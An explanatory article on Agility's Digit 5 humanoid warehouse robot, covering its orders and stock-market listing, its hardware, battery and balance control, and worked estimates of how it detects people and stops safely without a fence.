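# Agility's Digit 5 humanoid robot: how it works, its $300 million in orders and its planned 2027 launch

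## What Agility announced in September 2026

Digit 5 is a two-legged robot for factories and warehouses. Agility Robotics, a company in Salem, Oregon, unveiled it on 15 September 2026 in a press release, *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). "Cooperatively safe" is the company's own term for a robot that can work near people without a fence or wall between them, which no earlier Digit could do. The term describes a design goal, not a certification from a testing body.

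Digit 5 is a humanoid robot with two arms and two legs, about 1.81 metres tall and weighing 129 kilograms. Agility wants it to do a wider range of jobs than Digit 4, the model now at customers' sites, which mostly moves plastic bins. The new jobs include loading material onto machines, sorting parts and inspecting them, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report by Samantha Kelly published in Claims Journal. Instead of the fence, Agility offers software that recognises people, lights and sounds that warn them, and a separate safety computer that can stop the robot.

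Agility plans to give its first customers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and to make the robot generally available at the end of that year, somewhat later than it once intended. It had built about ten Digit 5s as of late November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

The company also reported more than $300 million in multi-year orders, compared with revenue of about $1.8 million in all of 2025. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Launches Digit 5*, wrote on launch day that customers across manufacturing, warehousing and logistics had placed the orders. In its securities filings, however, Agility attributes the whole sum to a single customer's three-year contract for 1,000 robots. Nexithon Technologies points out that this customer is a related party, meaning one tied to Agility by ownership, control or significant influence. The money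 also depends on Digit 5 meeting milestones, features and specifications, so Agility may not earn the full amount.

GeekWire had already reported the figure in June, from documents for Agility's merger with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a listed shell company set up to take a private business public. The merger's registration statement was filed on 4 September, eleven days before the unveiling, so the launch's audience included investors as well as warehouse managers. Agility's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 5 November.

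### A robot for buildings made for people

Warehouses and factories already use many robots, most of which look nothing like a person. Fixed arms are bolted to the floor and repeat their motions with great speed and strength, but they can only handle things within reach. Wheeled mobile robots carry loads from place to place but usually can't pick them up or put them down. In a profile of Agility, Contrary Research argues that these machines do well in tightly controlled settings but fall short where layouts vary and people move about, so people still do jobs like unloading trailers.

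Much of this leftover work is moving totes, the reusable plastic bins that carry goods through a warehouse. At a site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, wheeled robots bring the totes and a conveyor belt takes them away. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) describes how Digit lifts each tote off the wheeled robot and sets it on the belt. This is harder than it looks because Digit has to find the tote, grip it and stay upright while the load shifts its balance.

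An engineer could build a dedicated machine for that one handover, but the next gap in the process would need another machine. The argument for a humanoid is that aisles, shelves and workstations already suit a body of about human size, so one robot could in principle fill many such gaps without changes to the building. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* says Digit is meant to work in human-built places "without costly facility modification". Amazon gave much the same reason when it began testing Digit in 2023.

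On this view, the robot has a human shape so that it can fit the site, not so that it resembles a person. Jonathan Hurst, Agility's co-founder and chief robot officer, told investors in June 2026, "We've never set out to build a machine that looks like a person" (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*, Associated Press).

The drawback of legs is that the robot has to keep balancing, while a wheeled base stays upright when its motors stop. Kelly's report describes legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than wheeled machines. Wheels work well on a flat warehouse floor, so the added risk of legs is justified there only by what they let the robot reach and lift.

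### From Oregon State University to Digit 4

Agility began with research on walking. Hurst joined Oregon State University in 2008 as its first robotics professor, according to Willamette Week (2026), and studied how animals walk, run and balance to find out whether a machine could use the same mechanics. His laboratory built ATRIAS, a research robot that looked more like scaffolding than a person. Oregon State University (2020) credits it as the first robot to reproduce the dynamics of the human walking gait. However, some of its motors worked against each other, which wasted energy.

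In 2015 Hurst founded Agility with Damion Shelton and Mikhail Jones. Shelton had been a robotics doctoral student with Hurst at Carnegie Mellon University and had since started and sold a 3D imaging company. Jones was Hurst's graduate student and the lead developer of ATRIAS's control software. Agility licensed technology from the university and released its first product, Cassie, in 2017.

Cassie was a pair of legs with no upper body. It weighed half as much as the earlier Oregon State robots, and Hurst told I-Connect007 in *Agility Robotics Evolves from OSU Research, Aims to Revolutionize Robot Mobility* that it fixed the problem with the motors and added steering, feet and a sealed body that could go out in the rain. Agility initially aimed to sell Cassie to other research laboratories.

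Agility then created Digit by adding a torso, arms, sensors and more computing power to the legs. Contrary Research dates its introduction to 2019, while ONAMI, an Oregon organisation that lists Agility in its portfolio, gives 2018. The first planned use was parcel delivery. Ford took the first two robots off the production line and tested them with self-driving vehicles for the last stretch of delivery. By 2023, Digit's work had shifted to handling totes indoors.

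That year Agility showed Digit 4 (its filings write "Digit v4" and "Digit v5") at ProMat, a trade show in Chicago. It is 5 feet 9 inches tall and lifts up to 35 pounds (about 16 kilograms). It also has a head, though it could function without one. Earlier Digits had a laser scanner where a neck would be, and people nearby had no visual cue to which way the robot was facing or what it was about to do.

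Digit 4's knees bend backwards, like a bird's. Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, explained why at a 2024 conference: "Knees get in the way of picking things up" (Goldman, *Fortune*, 2024). Digit 5 instead has straighter, more human legs, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 noticed in the launch video (*Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人*, 2026).

Johnson had taken over from Shelton in March 2024, after holding senior posts at Microsoft and Qualcomm and running the augmented-reality company Magic Leap. In June 2024 GXO, which had piloted Digit in late 2023, signed a multi-year robots-as-a-service (RaaS) contract for it. Under RaaS, the customer pays a recurring fee that covers the robot, its software and its maintenance, and Agility keeps ownership. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) describes both this arrangement and Agility's other option, an outright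 sale with a yearly charge for software and upkeep. The difference matters for the $300 million in orders because under RaaS Agility has to build each robot before it can start collecting fees for it.

The company shortened its trading name from Agility Robotics to Agility in March 2026.

### Why the earlier robots work behind walls

Factories have long kept people away from industrial robots because the machines are large, fast and unable to tell when someone has stepped into their path. They usually put each robot in a workcell, an area surrounded by a fence or other guard. Digit is smaller than most industrial arms, but an operator can't make it safe just by cutting its power, as they can with a fixed arm. A two-legged robot falls over when it loses power and could land on the operator.

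Agility ran into this early. According to *Built for the Real World*, the company's account of its safety work from shortly before the launch, the only such protection on its third-generation Digit was a remote emergency stop. Its engineers then added a safety controller, a computer that can force the robot into a safe state. They placed it outside the robot, which created a new risk because the robot fell when the connection between the two failed.

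Agility next moved the controller onto the robot, where it could intervene if the main computer had a software fault or made a bad decision. It also added a controlled stop, which keeps the motors powered until Digit comes to rest and then cuts the current, and gave staff on the site a handheld control for intervening. Agility judged that these measures still could not guarantee the safety of people around the robot, so every Digit it had placed with a customer worked behind barriers.

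Digit 4 operates inside a cage, although some news reports have said that Digit already works without one. The mistake is easy to make because Agility Robotics, in its March 2026 announcement of the new name, wrote of "humanoids working alongside people, in practical environments". In November, two months after the unveiling of Digit 5, MoveTheNeedle.news still described the robots in service as working inside workcells and cooperative safety as something Agility was developing.

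The same correction applies to the 65,000 hours of operation that Agility reports for its robots. Koetsier cites those hours as part of the company's track record, right after describing the new safety system. The hours count as industrial experience, but they are very little evidence of how a Digit behaves with people walking past it, because the barriers were there to keep people away.

In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an Agility executive gave the example of a person walking down an aisle towards the new robot. The robot must first recognise that this is a human being and "not a stone pillar", and then make itself harmless, for instance by powering off parts of itself. The executive said that Agility had solved the problem. The company's written definition is more modest than the idea of a robot colleague might suggest, since Digit 5 is to share a space with people "at a safe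 distance".

The commercial argument for removing the walls comes mainly from Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer. He told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls" around it. If he meant feet, each enclosure covers 200 square feet, and 150 would take up 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 square metres), not counting walking space between them.

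A workcell may have worse drawbacks than the floor space it takes up. The reason to buy a humanoid was that it fits a building as it stands, and a workcell changes the building. The walls also keep a walking robot in one spot, where it competes with fixed arms at stationary work. A Digit that finishes unloading totes cannot go down the aisle to tend a machine unless the customer has built a second cell there and a guarded route to it. It also cannot do jobs in areas that people use all day.

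It is harder to say how much the barriers have held back sales. Diez is selling the robot that removes the need for them, and his 150 robots are hypothetical. Agility's October slides list three robots at GXO, and Nexithon Technologies puts the number at each customer below ten. With so few robots, enclosures are a nuisance but hardly a reason not to buy. Digit 4 has also been limited by its 35-pound lifting capacity and the time it spends charging. Customers may have kept their fleets small because of the walls, but they may equally have been waiting for a robot that did more work.

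Amazon invested in Agility in 2022 and has run several pilots with Digit. When GeekWire asked in June 2026 whether Amazon was an active customer, an Agility spokesperson said Agility looked forward to working with Amazon again once it had launched its next robot, "the first cooperatively safe humanoid". Amazon seems to be holding off until the robot can work without walls separating it from people, although this account comes from Agility, not Amazon.

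## The legs, battery and hands of Digit 5

Agility designed Digit 5 to lift more, reach higher and charge faster than Digit 4, and gave it new legs and interchangeable hands.

| | Digit 4 | Digit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 5 ft 9 in (1.75 m) | 5 ft 11 in (1.81 m) |
| Weight | about 140 lb (64 kg) in 2023, probably more now | 284 lb (129 kg) |
| Load | 35 lb (16 kg) | 50 lb (22.7 kg) |
| Highest reach | 5.5 ft (1.68 m) | 7.2 ft (2.2 m) |
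| Running time per charge | up to 4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Charging time | about half the running time | 9 minutes |
| Legs | knees bend backwards | straighter, closer to a person's |
| Hands | grippers, mainly for totes | paddle, pincer, claw or five fingers |

智东西 and Claims Journal reported Agility's own figures for Digit 5 at the launch. No customer had the robot then, so the figures are best read as design targets.

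Digit 4's weight is the least certain number in the table. The Robot Report gave it as about 140 pounds when Agility showed the robot at a trade show in 2023, and Contrary Research repeats that figure. The robot catalogue humanoid.guide lists 76 kilograms (168 pounds) in its specifications but 65 kilograms (143 pounds) in the description below them. New Equipment Digest's *Digit* lists 99 pounds, but for an older, shorter version. Agility announced new limbs, hands, batteries and safety hardware for Digit in March 2025, so the robots now at customers' sites probably weigh more than the one shown in 2023. Digit 5 lifts 43% more than Digit 4 and, if 140 pounds is still roughly right, weighs about twice as much.

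Agility expected the extra weight. In Agility Robotics' *Humanoid Robots* (2025), Hurst set out the minimum requirements for light industrial work: lift 25 kilograms, fit into narrow aisles, pick things up from the floor and raise them above six feet, and run for at least 90 minutes between charges. He concluded that a robot able to do all this would weigh over 100 kilograms and stand about six feet tall. Digit 5 closely fits that description, though its 22.7-kilogram load is slightly below his minimum.

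### Legs for repeated lifting

Hurst bases his argument for legs on work in narrow aisles with high shelves. A robot holding a heavy box overhead needs either a wide base or constant balancing, and a wide base won't fit the aisle. A robot can balance on wheels, as a Segway does, but the wheels have to roll back under the falling body, and a bump or a slippery patch can stop them, whereas a foot can step to a new place. Hurst adds that a wheeled robot would still need a way to bend down to the floor, which often ends up nearly as complicated as a leg. His argument is weaker where aisles are wide or loads stay near waist height, because a robot with a wide wheeled base can then do the work without balancing.

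Agility designed the new legs to cope better with repetitive lifting, according to Claims Journal. Motors heat up under load, so a motor that manages one heavy lift may overheat if it has to repeat it every half minute. *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde conçu pour travailler* (Loupia, 2026) describes 22.7 kilograms as a load the robot can lift repeatedly, a claim best tested by a full shift at that weight on a customer's line.

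The straighter shape may help with the heat. A straight leg carries weight down its length and needs little force from the knee motor, whereas a bent leg needs constant turning force to keep from folding. Suppose 100 kilograms of body and load sit above the knees, 20 centimetres to one side of the joints. The two knees together then have to supply about 200 newton-metres for as long as the robot holds that position. Digit 4 always stands in a crouch, so its knee motors have to supply this kind of force all day. But human-like knees bring back the problem Johnson described in 2024, that they get in the way when the robot picks something up, so Digit 5 may have to stand further from a shelf or bend more at the hips.

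Each joint is driven by an actuator, which combines a motor with a gearbox. Electric motors spin fast with little turning force, but a knee must move slowly with a lot of force, so the gearbox reduces the speed and increases the turning force. Digit 5's hips and knees use cycloidal actuators that Agility designed itself, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes* (2026).

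In a cycloidal gearbox, the motor turns an off-centre shaft that pushes a disc with rounded lobes around the inside of a ring of pins. If the disc has 20 lobes and the ring has 21 pins, each full turn of the motor rotates the disc by one lobe. The joint therefore turns 20 times more slowly than the motor, with nearly 20 times the turning force. The disc presses on many pins at once, whereas ordinary gears carry the load on one or two teeth at a time. This lets a fairly small gearbox survive the shocks that a walking robot's joints take at every step.

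Agility says it tested the new legs by suddenly pulling the floor away from under the robot. According to Le Fil Robotique, Digit 5 took a corrective step and kept hold of its load. The test is good evidence that the legs can react quickly under weight, but it is little help in predicting how they will hold up after a year of lifting.

### Hands and the jobs they allow

Digit 5's grippers attach through a mounting plate with a standard ISO pattern, so customers can also fit common tools from other manufacturers. Agility announced machine loading, sorting and inspection as tasks for the robot at the launch, and it also wants the robot to take in arriving goods and stack outgoing ones on pallets.

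The best hand for a job depends mostly on the shape of the objects involved. Paddles work for totes and boxes, which the robot can press between two flat surfaces, so they suit loading and unloading pallets. A claw can hook the rim of a basket or close around a metal part on its way into a machine. A pincer can pick small items out of a full bin, which is useful for sorting and sequencing (putting parts in the order an assembly line needs them). Five fingers help most with awkward shapes, and with inspection if the robot has to turn a part over in front of its cameras. They also add joints to control and small parts that can break, so a customer would probably choose a simpler tool if one works.

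Digit 4 already does some of this work. It moves totes for customers, and *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger* (Demaitre, 2026) lists machine tending and sorting among the robot's current tasks. Agility also demonstrated loading and unloading pallets at the ProMat trade show in 2025. There is the least evidence of Digit doing inspection and sequencing, which also depend most on the robot recognising what it is holding.

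Digit 5's ability to change its own hands is still in development. In *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, Ticong (2026) reports Diez as saying that engineers had shown the robot swapping one set of hands for another in the laboratory, and that autonomous changes were on the near-term roadmap. Until Digit 5 can do this reliably on a working site, a robot that unloads pallets in the morning and sorts small parts in the afternoon will need someone to supervise the change. Ticong also points out that long working hours are useful only if there is enough work to fill them. One job may not occupy a robot for 20 hours a day, so the value of the new battery depends partly on whether the robot can change hands to do other jobs.

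### Ninety minutes of work, nine of charging

Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and then charges for nine, so it can work at most 90 of every 99 minutes, or about 21.8 hours a day. Digit 4 gets about two hours of work from each hour of charging, so it can work at most two-thirds of the day, or 16 hours. Demaitre gives the same 16 hours for Digit 4 and about 22 for Digit 5, but describes the 22 hours as running time "on a charge". Because the battery lasts only 90 minutes, that figure only makes sense as hours per day.

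Agility achieved this by making the robot charge faster, but Digit 5 runs for less time per charge than its predecessor. The company's 2025 upgrade gave Digit up to four hours, although humanoid.guide lists only one hour. In an eight-hour shift, a Digit 4 with the four-hour battery stops work to charge once or twice, while a Digit 5 stops about five times. Digit 5 also has to charge about ten times as fast as it uses energy, which demands a lot from the battery and the charger.

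The trade-off looks favourable for a customer with many robots. Keeping ten workstations busy around the clock would take at least 15 Digit 4s but only 11 Digit 5s. One charger could serve all 11 if their charging times never overlapped.

Boston Dynamics' rival humanoid, Atlas, swaps batteries instead. Boston Dynamics (2026) lists a running time of four hours, or two with heavy lifting, and a battery swap that the robot carries out by itself in three minutes. Even with heavy lifting, Atlas could run for at most about 23.4 hours a day. Each robot needs only one spare battery, because it charges in an hour and a half while the other is in use.

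Atlas's halved running time also suggests how Digit 5 could fall short. If heavy loads cut its running time from 90 minutes to 45 and a charge still took nine, it could work at most 20 hours a day. Agility is aiming for more than 20, and Diez says some customers want a single robot to cover three shifts.

Even with the full 90 minutes per run, Digit could in theory work 20 hours a day only at a site where very little goes wrong and work never runs out. Twenty hours of work takes a little over 13 runs, which leaves 18 minutes per run from the remaining four hours. Charging uses nine of those minutes. The other nine have to cover the walk to the charger and back, docking, any faults, and waiting for totes to arrive. At the top speed of 5.4 kilometres an hour that humanoid.guide lists for Digit, the round trip to a charger 90 metres away takes two minutes. Faults and waiting are harder to limit,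 and a single half-hour stoppage uses up the nine-minute allowance for more than three runs.

The ceiling also leaves out the cost of battery wear. Crowe reports that Agility's financial projections assume a robot life of five years. At 20 hours a day, every day, that means about 24,000 charges. Common lithium-ion batteries last several hundred to a few thousand full charges, so Agility needs either an unusually durable battery or several replacements. Under a RaaS contract, Agility would pay for those replacements. A worn battery also holds less charge, so the robot has to recharge more often, which further reduces the nine minutes.

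### How the robot keeps its balance

Every load that Digit picks up changes its balance. If Digit 5 holds 22.7 kilograms half a metre in front of its body, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 7.5 centimetres. The robot has to lean back, shift its hips or take a step to keep that point over its feet. With a 64-kilogram Digit 4 holding its smaller maximum load in the same position, the centre of mass would move about 10 centimetres, because the lighter body is a poorer counterweight.

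The software that handles this is called whole-body control because it coordinates all the joints together instead of leaving the arms and legs to separate programs. Hurst places it near the bottom of a stack of control layers. Below it is the physics of the hardware, which absorbs impacts faster than any program can respond. Slower layers above it plan how to grasp a tote or interpret an instruction such as "clean up this mess", and cloud software assigns work across the fleet. The torso and arms also help the robot balance. It leans its torso to start and stop, and swings its arms to counteract twisting. Cassie struggled with this because it had no torso or arms.

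Agility trains the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that score well. Most of the training happens in simulation because there is no existing data on how a particular robot moves, and a real robot would fall over thousands of times while learning. According to NVIDIA, whose simulation software Agility uses, engineers training earlier Digits first built a virtual copy of the robot with every joint, mass and contact surface. They then varied the width of the aisles, the friction of the floor, the lighting and the force of shoves, and ran millions of practice episodes in parallel.

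A controller trained this way can learn to exploit errors in the simulator, for instance by relying on a grip that a real floor doesn't provide. Agility therefore runs the finished controller in a second simulator, MuJoCo, which calculates contact forces differently. If a behaviour works in one simulator but fails in the other, engineers can fix the weakness before they load the software onto a robot. NVIDIA says the method cut the time needed to develop and test a new controller from weeks to days, and that Digits trained this way have been deployed in warehouses and factories.

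Digit 5 has different knees from Digit 4, about twice the mass and a larger load, so Agility can't simply reuse a controller trained for Digit 4. But it can use the same method to train a new one, and the speed of that retraining is probably the method's main benefit for Digit 5. The test with the disappearing floor suggests that Agility already has a controller that works on the new legs, at least for that kind of disturbance.

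Better control makes falls rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Hurst writes that robots that have to balance "will fall", and lists falling with a load as a separate problem. If a Digit 5 fell while carrying its maximum load, about 150 kilograms would come down.

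## How Digit 5 detects people and makes itself safe

A standing Digit falls over when it loses power, unlike a fixed arm. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* lists this among the problems particular to humanoids.

Assuming its centre of mass is one metre above the floor, Digit 5 would release roughly 1,270 joules in a fall (129 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 1 m). That is about as much energy as its maximum load of 22.7 kilograms would release if dropped from 5.7 metres.

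If Digit 5 fell over without bending, it could hit someone standing up to 1.8 metres away. Starting five degrees off vertical, it would take about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor, and its head would land at about 7 metres per second. But its knees would probably fold when the motors lost power, so the robot would fall faster and land closer to its feet. Someone working next to it would have about a second, at best, to move out of the way.

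Agility therefore needs Digit 5 to detect people early and move into a position from which it can't fall on them. The motors have to keep running while it does so.

### What happens when someone walks up

Digit 5 monitors its surroundings with vision-based sensors, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. Software on an onboard computer searches the images for people.

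The software has to tell people apart from everything else because Digit works close to shelves, carts and conveyors. Many wheeled warehouse robots follow a simpler rule. They scan the floor around them with a laser and slow down or stop for any object inside a set zone. A robot that followed this rule could never reach into a rack. Digit 5 can approach a rack and still stop for a person, but its safety depends on the software never mistaking a person for part of the rack.

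Once the software has found the worker, the safety controller has to compare the worker's distance from the robot with the distance the robot needs to make itself harmless, to determine whether the worker is close enough to be in danger.

According to Agility's press release, which Tangermann quotes, Digit 5 can respond to people by "avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". The company probably intends the robot to steer around people when there is room, stand still when someone is passing, and sit when someone comes close. In Agility's promotional video, a person walks round a corner and the robot drops to its knees. The video shows what the response looks like, but Agility chose the scene and knew when the person would appear.

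Sitting makes the robot safer. If sitting lowers its centre of mass from one metre to half a metre, a fall releases half as much energy, about 630 joules. A robot resting on the floor can also switch off its motors without toppling.

Digit 5 uses lights and sounds to warn people nearby when it is about to move, according to Claims Journal. Digit 4 already has safety lights. Many factory workers wear ear protection and watch their own task, so the robot has to be safe even for a worker who misses every signal.

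### The computer that looks for people

The detection software runs on IGX Thor, an industrial computer made by the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that Agility was the first company to use parts of Halos for Robotics, NVIDIA's collection of safety hardware and software. Agility uses IGX Thor and Halos Core, the computer's operating software. The detection system is Agility's own, so NVIDIA's safety work on the platform covers only part of what must work for Digit to be safe around people.

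IGX Thor's main processors analyse images. NVIDIA gave a smaller, separate processor, the "functional safety island", its own power supply, clock and connections so that a crash in the main processors would not also stop the safety functions.

The computer also has more than 22,000 built-in checks for hardware faults. It can test its own circuits for hidden defects, and developers can run the same calculation on two different kinds of processor to see whether the results differ, which would indicate a fault. Halos Core collects the errors and passes them to the safety island and to a separate safety chip. Developers can choose a version that keeps the AI software and the safety-critical software in separate virtual machines. NVIDIA does not specify which version Agility uses, or how the safety island and Digit's own safety controller divide the work.

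These checks are good at catching broken hardware, but they can't tell when the computer is working and its software fails to detect a worker crouching behind a pallet. To address this kind of error, Agility Robotics says in its safety account that it wants to measure how often its AI models fail and why. It also wants to keep checking them after the robots go to work, because a model can become less accurate when conditions differ from those in its training.

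Neither Agility in that account nor NVIDIA in its descriptions of Halos gives the distance at which Digit 5 can detect a person, the share of people it misses, or the time it takes to react. These measurements would be the most useful evidence about the robot's safety.

Even a low miss rate matters in a large fleet. Suppose each robot meets 12 people an hour for 20 hours a day. A fleet of 1,000 robots, the number in Agility's largest contract, would have 240,000 encounters a day. If the software missed one person in 10,000, it would miss 24 people a day. Most would come to no harm, because the robot would be standing still or walking somewhere else, but a few might be in its path.

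### Safety hardware that began with Digit 4

Digit 5 builds on the safety hardware that Agility announced for Digit 4 in March 2025: a new way of stopping, a safety controller, emergency-stop buttons and a more dependable connection between the parts. This hardware stops the robot when a person or a computer commands it to, but it doesn't detect people.

Engineers divide stops into three categories:

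- A Category 0 stop cuts the power immediately.
- A Category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the machine has come to rest, then cuts the power.
- A Category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

A Category 0 stop would make a standing Digit fall, so Agility gave the robot a Category 1 stop. The robot has to end that stop in a position it can hold without its motors, such as sitting, because it would still fall if the power went off while it was standing. A Digit 5 that stands still while someone walks past is in effect making a Category 2 stop, because its motors have to keep it balanced. Standing still is quicker than sitting and interrupts the work less, but the person's safety then depends on the balancing software and every leg motor continuing to work.

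Digit 4 has an emergency-stop button on its body and another on a wireless handheld control. Such buttons are standard on factory machines but were not on humanoids. Melonee Wise, Agility's chief product officer at the time, told a trade-show audience that the industry lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability", Tech Briefs reported. The handheld button is safer to use because a person reaching for the one on the robot has to stand where the robot could fall on them.

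The stop command travels to the motors over EtherCAT, a fast network common in industrial machines that also connects Digit's controllers and sensors. Agility added a safety protocol called FailSafe over EtherCAT, which attaches a check code to each safety message and sets a time limit for the next one. If a message arrives damaged or late, the receiving device goes into its safe state. A broken connection therefore stops Digit, but with the Category 1 stop it no longer causes the falls that occurred with Agility's older external controller.

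### What performance level d means

The safety controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a simple, sturdy industrial computer. Agility Robotics says that Digit 4's safety PLC provides functions that meet "performance level d". Performance levels run from a, the least reliable, to e, the most reliable, and describe how likely a safety function is to fail in a way that would stop it from working when someone needed it.

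At level d, the probability of a dangerous failure is between 0.00001 and 0.0001 percent per hour, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. That is an average of one failure every one million to ten million hours of operation. A single robot working 20 hours a day would take about 137 years to reach a million hours. A fleet of 1,000 would run for 7.3 million hours a year, so it could be expected to have between about one and seven dangerous failures annually. Each would injure someone only if a person needed protection before staff or the robot's own checks found the fault.

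Agility's 65,000 hours of operation are far too few to show that dangerous failures happen less than once per million hours. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. Engineers therefore calculate a performance level from how reliable the components are, how much they are duplicated and how well the system checks for faults.

Stopping Digit 5 for a pedestrian also depends on more than the PLC. The sensors have to capture the person, the software has to recognise them, the PLC has to issue the command and the motors have to carry it out. If the software doesn't report the person to the PLC, the PLC can't stop the robot for them, however reliable it is. A performance level for the whole system would be much more informative than one for the PLC alone. Whether Digit 5 has one depends on its certification.

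### How much room the robot needs

Industrial robots that work near people without a fence often use a calculation called the protective separation distance. It is the smallest gap between person and robot at which the robot can still stop in time, assuming that the person keeps walking straight towards it:

separation distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + margins

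The reaction time runs from when the person comes into view to when the robot starts to brake. The margins allow for errors in the measured positions and for an arm stretched out in front of the person.

Agility has not given these values for Digit 5 in its safety account, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves towards the person at 1.0. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and 0.8 seconds to stop. In that full second, the person covers 1.6 metres. The robot covers 0.2 metres while reacting and 0.4 metres while braking at a constant rate. With a margin of 0.8 metres, the separation needed is 3.0 metres.

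| Case | Person's travel | Robot's travel while reacting | Robot's stopping distance | Margins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.2 s | 1.6 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 0.8 m | 3.0 m |
| Same speed, reacts in 0.7 s | 2.4 m | 0.7 m | 0.4 m | 0.8 m | 4.3 m |
| Robot at 1.5 m/s | 2.2 m | 0.3 m | 0.9 m | 0.8 m | 4.2 m |
| Robot at 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.8 m | 2.0 m |
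| Robot at 1.0 m/s, takes 2 s to stop and sit | 3.5 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 0.8 m | 4.9 m |

The two rows with a different walking speed assume that the robot brakes equally hard, so its stopping time changes with its speed.

Every extra tenth of a second spent on detection adds 26 centimetres to the distance needed between the person and the robot, because both keep moving while the computer works. Sitting needs even more room in this example because the person is still approaching, even though the robot has stopped walking for most of those two seconds.

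The standard calculation also leaves out the danger of a fall. In the 3.0-metre case, the robot ends up standing 0.8 metres from the person, well within the 1.8 metres it could reach by falling. The robot would have to start braking at least four metres away to stay out of falling range, or sit down before the person got close. This is probably the main reason Agility made sitting one of the responses.

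In an aisle less than three metres wide, a pedestrian passing a walking Digit 5 has to come within all of these distances except the one for slow walking. The robot would have to stop or sit each time, which would reduce its output. In a 2025 demonstration, Digit moved 66 totes an hour, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). If sitting, waiting and standing up again took 20 seconds, one passer-by every five minutes would reduce that to about 62 totes an hour, and one every minute would reduce it to 44.

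A customer would probably accept the smaller loss to remove the walls, but the larger one cuts the robot's work by a third. Digit 5 may therefore suit aisles that people enter occasionally much better than busy ones.

### Hidden people, shoves and false alarms

The calculation assumes that the robot can see the person from far enough away. A rack at a corner may hide a worker until the robot is two metres away. With the numbers above, Digit 5 would have to approach that corner at about half a metre per second, because at full speed it would need three metres to stop. If it had to walk four metres at half speed in each direction for every tote, each trip would take eight seconds longer, and output would drop from 66 totes an hour to 58 even if nobody came round the corner.

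Cameras mounted in the building can show the robot what is around a corner. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* uses Digit as its example of "inside-out" safety, in which the robot relies on its own sensors, and recommends adding external cameras where blind corners or high racks hide people. Agility has begun working on this with FORT Robotics, which makes safety systems for machines. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a handheld control that lets a manager stop a robot immediately, and systems that extend Digit's awareness beyond its own sensors.

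NVIDIA's design for external cameras suggests how this could work. It tracks people and vehicles across several cameras, discards reports that arrive too late, and signals the robot to slow down or stop. Another program checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those the AI was trained on, such as a suddenly darkened room. If it finds a problem, the system relies on the robot's own safety functions instead of the external cameras. NVIDIA demonstrates the design with a forklift loading trailers, and does not say that Digit has the same check on its onboard sensors.

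External cameras would let Digit 5 walk past an empty corner at full speed. A few cameras would change the building much less than a workcell's plexiglass enclosure does, but the customer would still have to install them, keep them clean and redo the coverage when the racks move.

Digit 5 would release more energy in a fall if it were carrying a load: about 1,490 joules with 22.7 kilograms held at the height of its centre of mass, compared with 1,270 without a load. An earlier Digit could slow its fall with its arms, according to New Equipment Digest, but a robot holding a tote doesn't have its hands free. It could drop the tote, but a full load dropped from the top of its 2.2-metre reach could hit a person, and would reach the floor at 6.6 metres per second. A Digit lifting a tote onto a high shelf also has to lower it or put it down before it can sit safely, so it needs to detect people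 earlier than a Digit with empty hands.

If someone bumps into a Digit that has just stopped for them, the robot may have to step to stay upright, and the step could land on the person's foot. Freezing every joint would make the robot fall, so the safety system has to permit recovery steps even after a standing robot has stopped.

Digit 5's weight helps it recover from a push. A push of 100 newtons for half a second would set a 129-kilogram robot moving at about 0.4 metres per second, and the robot would need to shift its support by about 12 centimetres to recover. A 64-kilogram robot, Digit 4's listed weight in 2023, would need to shift it by about 25 centimetres. Agility's simulated training includes shoves, but a cart or forklift can push much harder than a person.

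False alarms are less dangerous but could make the robot useless. If the software examines 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour, one false detection in every 10,000 images would stop the robot about 11 times an hour, perhaps for a coat on a hook or a reflection in shiny wrapping. Agility could make the software wait for three more images to confirm a detection, but that would add a tenth of a second to the reaction time and so 26 centimetres to the separation distance. Agility could also require the software to be more certain before it stops the robot, but the software might then miss more people. If needless stops keep interrupting their work, staff may look for ways to switch the system off.

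### Are legs too unpredictable?

Legged robots are less predictable than wheeled ones mainly because of how they balance. A wheeled robot with a wide base can brake and stay where it stops, but a legged robot may suddenly step sideways to keep its balance, and nobody nearby can tell where its foot will land. The warning lights don't help much, because they can signal only movements that the software has planned.

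Agility does not reply directly to the objection in the Claims Journal article that raises it, but the company has answered parts of it elsewhere. If Hurst is right that any robot lifting heavy boxes in a narrow aisle has to balance, then Digit should be compared there with a balancing robot on wheels, which would also fall if it lost power. In an open area, a stable wheeled robot is still safer.

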